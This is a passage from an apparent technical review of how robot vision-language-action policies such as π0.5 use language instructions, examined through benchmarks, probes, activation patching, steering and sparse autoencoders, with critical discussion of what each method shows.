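The scores on LIBERO-Goal are low because its ten tasks share one scene. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that when *k* tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/*k* of the time. Such a policy behaves the same way whatever the instruction, so if no episode completes two tasks, its chances of completing the ten tasks add up to at most 1, and its average success is at most 10 per cent. Scores of 11.7 and 12.0 are close enough to this limit that chance could explain the excess. In LIBERO-Object, every scene has its own target, so the limit is 100 per cent.

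The random-noun scores are harder to interpret. The researchers chose which nouns to replace by matching each instruction against a list of 45 object words, and the published list does not contain soup, milk, ketchup, salad dressing or orange juice. If they used the list as published, they replaced only the word "basket" in half the LIBERO-Object instructions and left the target's name unchanged. In that case, the small drop on that suite is weak evidence that π0.5 ignores the name. Target replacement is a better test because it always changes the name.

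#### Empty instructions

When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6 per cent of LIBERO-Object episodes and 5.8 per cent of LIBERO-Goal episodes, compared with 91.0 and 92.6 per cent normally. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with and without language input. The table shows both sets of results for π0.5 alongside the random-sentence results.

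| LIBERO suite | Empty prompt | No language input | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.0 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Object | 31.6 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| Goal | 5.8 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Long | 56.6 | 71.6 | 78.6 |

In separate tests, all three groups found by far the lowest success on LIBERO-Goal, as expected given that its tasks share a scene. Success rates vary more on the other suites, and the scene does not explain that variation. The task in LIBERO-Object can be identified from the scene alone, but π0.5 still failed in most of Grant and colleagues' episodes with an empty prompt.

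Other policies differed even more on LIBERO-Object. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes, while SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, failed in all 500. SmolVLA also failed in all 12 trials with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. Without language, a policy's success is limited by how much the scene reveals about the task. It also depends on how badly an unfamiliar prompt disrupts the policy, and an empty prompt is unfamiliar because every demonstration comes with an instruction.

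One way to avoid that disruption is to train a policy without instructions from the start. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a policy succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model trained with instructions. On those tasks, the model could get nearly all the information it could use from the images.

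Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do the task. It did the task anyway in 96.7 per cent of 30 episodes, slightly more often than with the normal instruction (86.7 per cent). They reasonably take this as a sign that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions. But π0.5 may still use some of the words, since a policy that picks out "soup" and "basket" and skips "do not" would behave the same way. The researchers call their prompts basic and say that instructions involving several objects would provide stronger evidence.

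### New objects, destinations and actions

Jiang and colleagues' target replacement changes only the object named in the instruction, and the destination is always the basket. Two benchmarks published earlier in 2026 cover more kinds of change.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual"), a set of 50 tasks in four suites, from existing LIBERO layouts. The targets in CF-Spatial are objects that were only background in the original tasks, and those in CF-Object are alternative objects. CF-Long has new targets in longer tasks, and CF-OOD uses objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The benchmark records both the requested task and the one the policy learned in that scene. A looser measure, the grounding rate, counts a trial if the gripper touches the object.

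Averaged over the suites, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of trials and the original one in 65.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent and the original one in 83.6 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how often each policy chose an object, because the gripper can brush against one object on its way to another.

Hou and Zhao's LangGap also keeps the layouts and adds 59 tasks to LIBERO's 40. Some of the new instructions change the destination ("on the stove" instead of "on the plate"), the phrase that picks out one of two bowls, or the action, such as opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl. The researchers checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible, then ran π0.5 on each one 20 times. Its success rate fell from 93.8 per cent on the original tasks to 21.4 per cent on the new ones.

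The next table compares π0.5's results on the three tests, as percentages of trials. LangGap does not report how often the policy completed the original task.

| Test | What the new instruction changes | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target replacement | object | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| CF-Object | object | 5.8 | 66.8 |
| CF-Spatial | object, formerly background | 24.4 | 56.9 |
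| CF-Long | targets in a longer task | 15.8 | 50.4 |
| CF-OOD | object, absent from fine-tuning | 6.9 | 69.6 |
| LangGap, 38 tasks | object | 29.3 | |
| LangGap, 13 tasks | destination | 0.0 | |
| LangGap, 5 tasks | description of the object's location | 11.0 | |
| LangGap, 3 tasks | action on a drawer | 31.7 | |

Different groups ran nearly the same experiment for the first two rows, and their results agree well. LangGap's higher figure for changed objects is an average over tasks whose success rates range from 0 to 80 per cent. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds when the new instruction matches a pattern from training. Their tasks also come from several suites, including LIBERO-Goal, where the policy had to learn to use the instruction.

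The most striking result is that the policy completed none of the 260 episodes with a changed destination. In LIBERO-Spatial, every demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate, so training never required the policy to use the destination in the instruction. This can't fully explain the result, because some of the 13 tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, where destinations vary. Hou and Zhao conclude that the policy never redirects to a new destination. However, they count only completed tasks, so an arm that carried the bowl towards the stove and dropped it would also score zero.

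#### Removing the usual object

If the familiar target attracts the arm, removing that target should help the policy reach the requested object. Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. The rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object rose from 39.3 to 68.5 per cent, and its success rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The contact rate also rose for π0, from 70.9 to 92.7 per cent, and for OpenVLA-OFT, from 6.8 to 31.9 per cent.

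Because this experiment intervenes on the scene, it provides evidence that the old target's presence caused some of the failures. Part of the gain may come from the gripper touching the right object by accident, which is more likely with fewer objects on the table. Accidental contact does not explain why π0.5 also completed the requested task more than twice as often. In many trials, π0.5 could apparently find and fetch the requested object, but did so only when the usual one was gone. OpenVLA-OFT still missed the requested object in about two thirds of trials, so competition between the two objects does not fully explain its failures.

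### What happens to the requested object's name

Jiang and colleagues examined the policies' internals to find out what happened to the new instruction. They concluded that the policies have a grounding gap, meaning that they encode the requested object but this encoding does not determine which object the robot picks up. The gap has at least two possible causes. The network may encode the word "milk" without connecting it to the carton in the image. Or it may identify the carton correctly, but a habit tied to the scene may determine the movement instead. The researchers took several measurements, which differ in how much they reveal about each cause.

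#### Reading out unfinished actions

One measurement applies the policy's own output layer to the action generator's intermediate activations, giving a provisional action at every layer and denoising step. The researchers recorded the inputs from a successful episode, reran the policy on them with altered instructions, and measured the squared difference between the provisional actions under the original and altered instructions. They kept the images, the robot's state and the starting noise the same, so only the words could cause a difference.

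In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the provisional actions most, names of other visible objects changed them less, and names of absent objects changed them least. The instruction therefore affects how the policies compute the action. However, the squared difference measures only the size of the change, so it cannot show whether the action moved towards the milk. The data also come from one successful episode per policy, so the ordering is only suggestive and needs repeating on more tasks.

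#### Probes that read the instruction

Linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. This is the main evidence that the policies encode the object, but it is weaker than it appears because the probes read the average of the activations at the positions of the instruction's own words.

Only the object's name varies between instructions. Before the first layer, the average for "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" is identical in every scene and differs from the average for ketchup. Each object occurs in six of the ten scenes, so a probe trained on milk in some scenes could identify it in the others from the word alone. Later layers change these vectors but build on what they receive, so the word can easily remain readable. Success here therefore shows that the policy has kept the name but, as Jiang and colleagues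 say in their appendix, it does not show that the policy has linked the name to an object in the image.

A more informative probe would read the image positions and predict whether each patch shows the requested object. The experimenter would train it on some objects and test it on others, so it could not succeed by learning names. If the probe worked on trials in which the arm went to the wrong object, that would favour the second explanation, in which the policy finds the carton but a habit determines where the arm goes.

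The probes for scene identity are more informative than those for the object. Both used only the instruction positions and were nearly perfect, but the words can't identify the scene because each object name occurs in six scenes. Attention must therefore have carried information from the image into these positions.

#### The instruction's share of the action

The researchers then estimated how much the instruction positions contribute to the action. For each source position, they summed the vectors that attention passes from it to the action generator, over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), and measured the length of the sum. The instruction's share is the total length for its positions divided by the total for all positions. For π0.5, the share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated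 benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5 to 23.4 per cent, 13.5 per cent and about 12 per cent, respectively.

A quarter of the total is a lot for one short sentence when the images take up several hundred positions, although Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak. The share also poorly predicts how much the instruction matters to behaviour. Random sentences lowered π0.5's success by about a third on both RoboTwin (from 72.8 to 48.9 per cent) and LIBERO-Object, although the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO. The instruction positions also carry information about the scene, so their share does not measure language alone.

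#### From objects to scenes

In two-dimensional maps of π0.5's instruction activations, those from the base model clustered by requested object. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, activations in the first layer still clustered by requested object, but those in the middle layers clustered by scene.

To put numbers on this shift, the researchers expressed the averaged instruction vectors from both versions as weighted sums of the same 12 patterns, with no negative weights. For each pattern, they fitted the weights using the scene, the requested object, or both, and computed

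*U*(scene) = *R*²(both) − *R*²(object)

*U*(object) = *R*²(both) − *R*²(scene)

Suppose the object alone explains 70 per cent of the variation in a pattern's weight, the scene alone explains 20 per cent, and the two together explain 90 per cent. Subtracting the scene's 20 from the joint 90 leaves 70 per cent that only the object explains, and subtracting the object's 70 leaves 20 per cent that only the scene explains. After fine-tuning, the share that only the scene explains grew and the share that only the object explains shrank for all 12 patterns, at every layer analysed from the second onwards.

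This shift is consistent with training on scenes that each had one target. But it may also be harmless, because a policy that follows instructions well must combine the words with the scene, which would also make its instruction activations vary more between scenes. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the same scenes with several instructions for each would help distinguish these explanations. If the resulting policy followed instructions and showed the same shift, the shift could not explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues do not claim a causal mechanism for any of these internal findings.

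Grant and colleagues gave the policies no instruction and edited the vision-language model's activations at the instruction positions. This restored the choice of goal in four of five policies, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action network. Activations at these positions can therefore control what the robot does, at least when no written instruction competes with them. This makes the grounding gap more likely to come from the activations the fine-tuned policy normally produces there, or from a stronger influence elsewhere, than from a missing connection between these positions and the action.

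### Where instruction changes take effect

The most direct evidence on where language enters the action comes from Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, who studied the action generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("right" for "left"), names of absent objects, and an empty string. They then copied one layer's activations from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one. The effect of layer *ℓ* is

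effect(*ℓ*) = error(altered instruction, original activations at *ℓ*) − error(altered instruction)

where the error is the flow-matching loss against the demonstrated action. A layer with a large effect carries information from the instruction that matters to the predicted action.

Copying every layer in turn takes many runs, so the researchers first estimated the effects from gradients (attribution patching), then checked selected layers by copying. The estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so the estimated layer map for π0.5 is nearly useless and only its measured effects deserve much weight. By the formula, a negative effect means that the original activations reduced the error, but the researchers interpret negative values the opposite way when discussing late layers. The sizes of the effects are therefore more reliable than their signs.

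Instruction changes took effect mainly in the first ten or so of GR00T's 32 layers, with peaks at layers 3, 5 and 7 for reversed directions. This pattern matches the model's design, in which the action generator reads the instruction's tokens only at every fourth layer. In π0.5, the early layers and some later ones reacted most. Wulff and Cangelosi consider the link between these patterns and the architectures a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

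Both models reacted strongly when the instruction reversed a direction or was empty, but weakly when it named an object absent from the scene. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with an absent object's name had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' provisional actions also changed least for absent objects, so two different methods gave the same result for the same two models.

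#### What this means for the grounding gap

The patching study supports one part of the grounding gap. Instruction changes reach the action generator and alter its output, so the failures in target replacement aren't caused by the words failing to reach it. The study also qualifies the idea, because "left" and "right" affected the predicted movement much more than object names did. A policy may have learned to use the words that distinguished tasks in its training data while making little use of the others.

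The study can't show that the policies use directions correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi compare every prediction with the original demonstration, so the error rises whether the arm correctly follows the altered instruction to the other plate or moves somewhere useless. They never executed the actions predicted from the altered instructions, and they didn't systematically test target replacement, in which the instruction names a different visible object.

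They also found that reversed directions barely changed the overall similarity structure of GR00T's activations, even though they had one of the largest effects on the action. A small change in the activations can therefore have a large effect on the movement. This is a reason for caution about the shift from objects to scenes, because that finding describes what accounts for most of the variation in the activations and may miss a small component that controls the choice.

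The weak response to object names may be partly due to which moments were tested. The researchers sampled moments at random from whole demonstrations, and in many of them the arm is already holding the object or is close to it. The image then shows which object to move, so the name adds little. Averaging over such moments could hide a strong effect in the short period before the arm starts moving toward a particular object. Repeating the measurement in that period, and replacing the object's name with that of another visible object, would test the grounding gap more directly.

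## Steering, sparse features and the limits of tools from language models

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs to change what it does. Grant and colleagues steered a policy when they restored a robot's goal by editing activations at the instruction positions. Other researchers have steered policies to make robots move more slowly, lift objects higher or pick up a particular object. Most of their methods come from research on language models, where adding a suitable vector to the activations can change the topic or tone of the text.

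Steering avoids one weakness of probes because the experimenter changes the policy's activations and observes whether the robot's movement changes. But the result may not show whether the policy relies on those activations in ordinary use, or what they represent.

### Clamping neurons that match a word

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward network as well as attention. For an input vector *x*, its output is a weighted sum:

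FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

Each vector *w*ᵢ belongs to one neuron and is fixed after training. The neuron's activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) sets how much of the vector the layer adds. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Häon and colleagues apply that matrix directly to each *w*ᵢ and list the tokens with the highest scores. For one neuron in PaliGemma, the list includes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

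Researchers took ten random neurons from every layer of PaliGemma and of the robot policy built on it, and checked whether at least 4 of each neuron's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Such neurons were about equally common in both models, so robot training had not erased the word associations.

To steer, the researchers choose a cluster *S* of neurons whose tokens share a theme, such as "slow", and clamp their activations to a fixed number *α*. The layer's output then changes by

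Σ (*α* − *f*ᵢ(*x*)) *w*ᵢ, summed over the neurons in *S*

If a neuron's activation is 1, setting it to *α* = 10 makes the layer add nine extra copies of the neuron's vector. If the activation is already 10, nothing changes.

#### Effects in simulation and on a robot arm

In LIBERO-Long, clamping "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the gripper 27.7 per cent farther on average than clamping "slow" ones. The clusters had 10 or 20 neurons, and *α* ranged from 2 to 20. The standardised difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 over ten comparisons, so in at least one setting the "fast" neurons produced slightly less movement. Distance is also an incomplete measure of speed, since an arm travels farther if it overshoots a mug and comes back.

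Clamping "up" neurons in the early layers caused an average displacement of only 0.007, compared with 0.086 for the late layers and 0.098 for all layers. These displacements are along the Y axis, but Buurmeijer and colleagues treat *z* as vertical in the same simulator, so it is unclear how much of the movement was upward.

For the real-robot test, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. They recorded 75 episodes of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, with varying lift heights, and 120 episodes of the arm putting a toy seal on a plate, at varying speeds. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. In ten runs per condition, clamping "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts and clamping "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but clamping "high" or "fast" neurons produced results much like the unmodified policy's. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had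 a weaker effect than clamping, and boosting random neurons had almost none.

The speed result concerns only predicted movements. At every step the researchers computed the action under each condition, but the robot always executed the unmodified policy's action. All conditions therefore received the same images, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that a steered robot would finish the task slowly. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

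### Turning a probe into a controller

Buurmeijer and colleagues find a steering direction by training a probe on robot data, without using words. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they average one layer's activations over all token positions to get a vector *x*, and train a linear probe, *w* · *x* + *b*, to predict a feature such as how high the robot lifts a bowl. The user chooses a permitted range for the feature. If the prediction is inside it, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it looks for the shortest vector *u* that moves the prediction to the nearest limit, *c*. This requires

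*w* · *u* = *c* − prediction

Any part of *u* at right angles to *w* would add length without changing the prediction, so the shortest solution points along *w*:

*u* = (*c* − prediction) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

Suppose *w* = (3, 4), the predicted lift is 0.25 metres and the upper limit is 0.10 metres. The gap is −0.15 and ‖*w*‖² is 25, so *u* = (−0.018, −0.024). The controller adds *u* to the vector at every position, which shifts the average by *u* and leaves the differences between positions unchanged.

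This calculation guarantees only that the probe's output will be inside the range. The bowl may still go too high, so the controller needs testing on complete episodes.

#### Results on complete episodes

In tests of π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, the researchers required the robot to lift the bowl either by less than 0.10 metres or by more than 0.20. The controller greatly increased the share of episodes that met each requirement and kept task success high, while adding about 1 per cent to computing time. Häon and colleagues' method met the 0.10-metre requirement in about 74 per cent of episodes but never met the 0.20-metre one. Their results on the UR5 were similar, in that "low" worked and "high" did not. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well, so controlling height doesn't require access to the network's activations.

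Clipping is less suited to controlling which grasp or object the policy chooses. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which π0.5 made the preferred choice, based on 100 episodes per method for the simulated bottle and 50 for each real-robot task.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Clamped neurons | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
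| Coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The controller did not have to overcome a strong preference to get its two perfect scores, because the unmodified policy already chose each object about half the time. π0.5 did show a strong preference in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement test, where it approached the scene's usual object in the large majority of trials. The mug result is better evidence that steering can overcome a preference, because the unmodified policy usually grasped the rim.

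*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* reported in an earlier abstract that features relevant to action were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA. The current version reports that information about states and actions can be read from all four policies it covers. Action probes differed more in accuracy between simulated and real data than between architectures. These results remove much of the apparent conflict with Lu and colleagues' high probe scores for OpenVLA.

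### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a feature for which somebody has supplied labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. The idea behind it is that a network may store more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. The SAE tries to separate them by rewriting each vector *h* as a combination of a few features:

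*z* = TopK(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The first line computes an activation for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. The second line rebuilds the vector by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². This objective doesn't require a feature to have a meaning, so researchers have to look at when each feature is active and test what happens when they change it.

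#### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on eight layers of π0.5. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different episodes, and memorised if it belongs to particular demonstrations. They labelled a random sample by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from statistics such as these:

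- coverage, the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active;
- onset count, how often it switches on in an episode where it is active;
- relative run length, the share of the episode that each activation lasts;
- peak activation, averaged over the episodes where it is active.

For example, a feature that switches on briefly at two grasps per episode, in 70 of 100 episodes, has a coverage of 0.7 and an onset count of 2. A feature that stays on through most of just two near-identical episodes out of the 100 has a coverage of 0.02 and an onset count of 1. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics and three others to compare VLA policies with world-action models.

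Most of the features Swann and colleagues found were memorised. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased the share of memorised features, while training on DROID, a large and varied collection of real-robot recordings, produced a larger share of general ones. Knowledge insulation, which keeps action training from degrading the vision-language model's representations, also produced a larger share of general features. Steering individual general features changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched the features' apparent meanings, across tasks and scenes.

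This fits the earlier evidence that narrow training data encourage shortcuts, but the statistics don't distinguish an object from its usual place. If the basket stands in the same spot in many episodes, a feature for "gripper above this spot" would switch on briefly in all of them and look general. A feature for a rarely used object could look memorised even if it responded to that object in any location. An SAE trained on a small dataset may also assign features to individual episodes simply because this reduces its error, so the share of memorised features doesn't directly measure how much the policy has memorised.

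#### Features linked to events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reduce each path of the robot's gripper to the fewest points whose connecting straight lines stay close to the original path. These points often mark a grasp or a release. They group similar points within a task and look for features that spike, switch on or switch off at those points. The method would miss an object slipping from a still gripper, because the slip would leave no such point.

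To test a feature, they multiply its activation by *α* and add only the resulting change to the original vector:

*h*′ = *h* + (*α* − 1) *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction. Setting *α* = 0 removes the feature, and *α* = 1.5 strengthens it by half. The table shows the success rate on LIBERO, in per cent, after removing one feature at a time, for features linked to events, features with the highest average activation over the task, and random features.

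| Where | No edit | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the event features matter more than the most active ones, which is good evidence that the ranking picks out useful features. But removing a feature chosen for one task harmed other tasks almost as much, so these features probably correspond to movements that many tasks share. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from working. This shows that the expert is fragile, but we can infer little from it about what each feature does.

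Grant and colleagues found a similar contrast. In most layers of the action generators in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, removing one feature lowered success by at least half in 40 per cent or more of the combinations they tested. The share was below 10 per cent at almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA's expert and the one-billion-parameter X-VLA.

### What a steering result establishes

Steering shifts a policy's activations along a chosen direction and estimates P(movement | do(activations shifted)). If the effect is clear compared with a random shift of the same size, this establishes that the direction can causally affect the robot's action, but more evidence is needed to call it a "used representation".

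Suppose a policy computes

movement = *s* + *m*

where *s* comes from the image and *m* is an activation that is zero in every ordinary episode. An experimenter who sets *m* to 1 will move the arm, although *m* has never contributed to a decision. To show that the policy uses *m*, the experimenter has to show that it varies in ordinary episodes and that holding it at its average changes what the robot does. Bringing the banana's share up to 100 per cent does not test this. Jin and colleagues' removal of features comes closer, since it takes away activity that was actually there, though it can also damage the network.

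Even a direction that the policy uses may not mean what its label suggests. Jin and colleagues looked for features that changed how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in two LIBERO tasks, testing three ranked and three random features in each. In one task, strengthening a ranked feature by half raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres, and all 20 trials succeeded. In the other, a random feature raised it by 6.1 centimetres, and all 30 trials succeeded. The random feature's effect was as predictable as those of many features that researchers name for their effects, but nothing else links it to height.

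Steering the choice of object has the same problem. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to episodes from the unmodified policy. If the banana was usually on the left in those episodes, a probe trained to predict "banana" could have learned "left", and steering along its direction would still make the arm fetch the banana. Swapping the banana with the fork on the right and applying the same shift would test this. The arm would go right if the direction encoded the banana, and left to the fork if it encoded the location.

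Grant and colleagues argue that steering single features can never distinguish an object from its usual location, because the two vary together in every learned feature, so they copied whole activations between tasks instead. The argument is persuasive for LIBERO, where objects rarely move, but too strong in general. DROID's scenes vary much more, and an experimenter can always move the object at test time, even if it never moved in training.

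*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* sorts SAE features by whether they are more strongly associated with hallucination failures or with clean successes. Because this method selects features by outcome, the ones associated with failures could be causes or effects of those failures, as could the attention shifts in the same paper.

### Low reconstruction error and failed episodes

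Researchers usually check an SAE by measuring how much of the activations' variance it explains. Jin and colleagues also replaced OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the robot. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. For π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95 per cent at every layer tested, including one where the SAE explained only 95.9 per cent of the variance.

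Explained variance can be a poor measure of an SAE's quality because a few directions may account for nearly all the variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10,000 and does not affect the robot's movement, while another has a variance of 1 and determines whether the gripper closes. An SAE that reproduces the first perfectly and loses the second explains 99.99 per cent of the variance, but a robot running on its reconstruction can no longer grasp.

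Grant and colleagues' results show another way to lose information. Policies such as π0.5 use a separate position for each movement in an action chunk. The researchers compared SAEs that process each position separately with SAEs that process the average over positions. The table gives the success rate (%) when SAE reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Policy | Each position separately | Average over positions |
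|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80 | 7 |
| SmolVLA | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| X-VLA | 51 | 80 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80 | 83 |

In a related test of averaging on π0.5, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the SAE explained more than 95 per cent of the variance. The averaging alone could explain the drop, because it removes the difference between early and late movements. If two positions hold the values 4 and 6, their average is 5, and even a perfect reconstruction of that average puts 5 in both positions.

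Adding a change to the original vectors as a residual, instead of replacing them, keeps that difference. Grant and colleagues report that this removed the collapse on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, which is odd because GR00T and X-VLA had not collapsed in the main comparison. For OpenVLA-OFT, it means that the failure came from how the experimenters wrote the reconstruction back, not from a lack of useful features in the average.

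Wulff and Cangelosi cite the finding as general evidence that averaging destroys information critical to action. The comparison across five policies supports a narrower conclusion, since averaging did no harm in three of them. With residual write-back, however, a robot can work normally with no feature edited even if the SAE is useless, because *h*′ equals *h* in Jin and colleagues' formula whenever *α* is 1.

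### Assumptions that hold for language models

*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a general explanation for such problems. Interpretability tools rely on properties that text models happen to have, and a VLA policy lacks between two and six of these, depending on its design. The tools still produce plausible numbers, but those numbers no longer mean what they do for text models. The guide sorts policies into seven types and lists seven cautions, A1 to A7. Its abstract lists five of the properties, and experiments on robot policies provide an example of each.

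A text model has one residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer adds to. π0.5 has two, one in its vision-language model and one in its action expert. Jin and colleagues' edits had little effect in the first but disastrous effects in the second. A researcher who tested only the vision-language model might conclude that no single feature matters to π0.5.

The logit lens, a common tool for text models, applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate activations to see which word the model is starting to predict. π0.5's action expert outputs continuous numbers and has no vocabulary, so the logit lens can't be used on it. OpenVLA does output tokens, but they now stand for movements, so their original text doesn't indicate the action.

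Researchers often compare an edit's effect from layer to layer, which assumes that the layers play similar roles. But SmolVLA's expert alternates between layers that read the vision-language model and layers that combine action positions with one another. π0.5's software discards the vision-language model's final output at the image and instruction positions. Editing that output would not affect the movement, whatever the output contained, so Jin and colleagues left that layer out.

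Tools from language models assume a single forward pass per output, but π0.5's expert runs ten times to produce one action chunk. Suppose an edit adds an error *e* to the direction that the expert estimates. Each step moves the chunk by a tenth of the estimated direction, so an edit at one step shifts the final chunk by about *e*/10 and an edit at all ten shifts it by about *e*, if later steps don't react to the change. Two studies could therefore report effects that differ tenfold for the same edit if one applies it at a single step and the other at all ten.

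Some tools from language models need a target token that can be verified. After "The capital of France is", a researcher can check the probability of "Paris", but a robot usually has many acceptable next movements. Wulff and Cangelosi used the recorded demonstration as the target, which counts a policy as wrong when it correctly follows a changed instruction. Measuring task success avoids this problem but misses changes that don't affect the outcome, such as a bowl rising six centimetres higher on its way to the same plate.

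### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can also push activations to values that never occurred in training. Häon and colleagues clamped neurons to values as high as 20 regardless of the image. A large change in movement may then reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar input, as with a blacked-out basket. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller reduces this risk by making the smallest change that produces the desired probe output, but even a small shift can be unusual. Keeping each shift within the range that activations cover along that direction in normal episodes would be a useful safeguard.

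Removing a feature can have the same effect as adding too much of one. Later layers adapt to a feature that is strongly active in every frame, even though it carries no information about the scene, so setting it to zero gives them an input they have never received. This could explain part of the drop in success for π0.5's action expert, where removing the most active features left almost no successes. Replacing each feature with its average value would test this, because it would remove the variation but keep the usual level.

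Jin and colleagues also varied *α* gradually between 0 and 1 in the action expert. Success rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range, so setting *α* slightly wrong could turn a mild adjustment into a failure. They restricted *α* in tests on a real arm because strong edits can cause large, dangerous movements. In these tests, π0.5 was told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the expert's layer 17 left the gripper farther from the requested chips, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour it approached.

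### Errors that build up over an episode

A text model's error on one word can be measured on that word, but a robot's error changes the next image it receives. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable mistake, only 13 per cent of 200-step episodes would succeed. This calculation exaggerates the effect of small deviations, because real policies can correct many mistakes, but it shows why 99 per cent accuracy at each step may not be enough.

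Jin and colleagues report that when OpenVLA ran on reconstructed activations, small errors shifted its choice among the 256 bins for each movement, and failed episodes typically ended with the arm almost still. When the arm barely moves, the next image is almost the same. Because OpenVLA has no memory, it then repeats the same tiny movement, and the robot stays stuck.

OpenVLA's action bins may explain much of this. Grant and colleagues also found that inserting SAE reconstructions reduced OpenVLA's success to zero at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, still succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes when the SAE processed each position separately. The two policies differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would give one trained network both kinds of output and compare them under the same reconstruction error.

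## Evidence linking internal representations to success in new scenes

Most experiments so far examined either a policy's representations or its success, often in scenes close to its training data. Linking the two requires measuring both in new scenes. The weakest such studies report only a correlation. Others change how a policy is trained and compare success rates, and a few alter a trained policy and run it in new scenes.

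### Nuisance reliance and success across tasks

Zhang and colleagues report the most direct correlation. They tested their fine-tuned π0.5 on its 18 AGNOSTOS training tasks and on 23 unseen tasks, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in 59.07 per cent of trials on seen tasks and 24.00 per cent on unseen ones. Among the unseen tasks, it averaged 28.74 per cent on the 13 that partly resemble the training tasks and 16.96 per cent on the ten that share no objects or movements with them.

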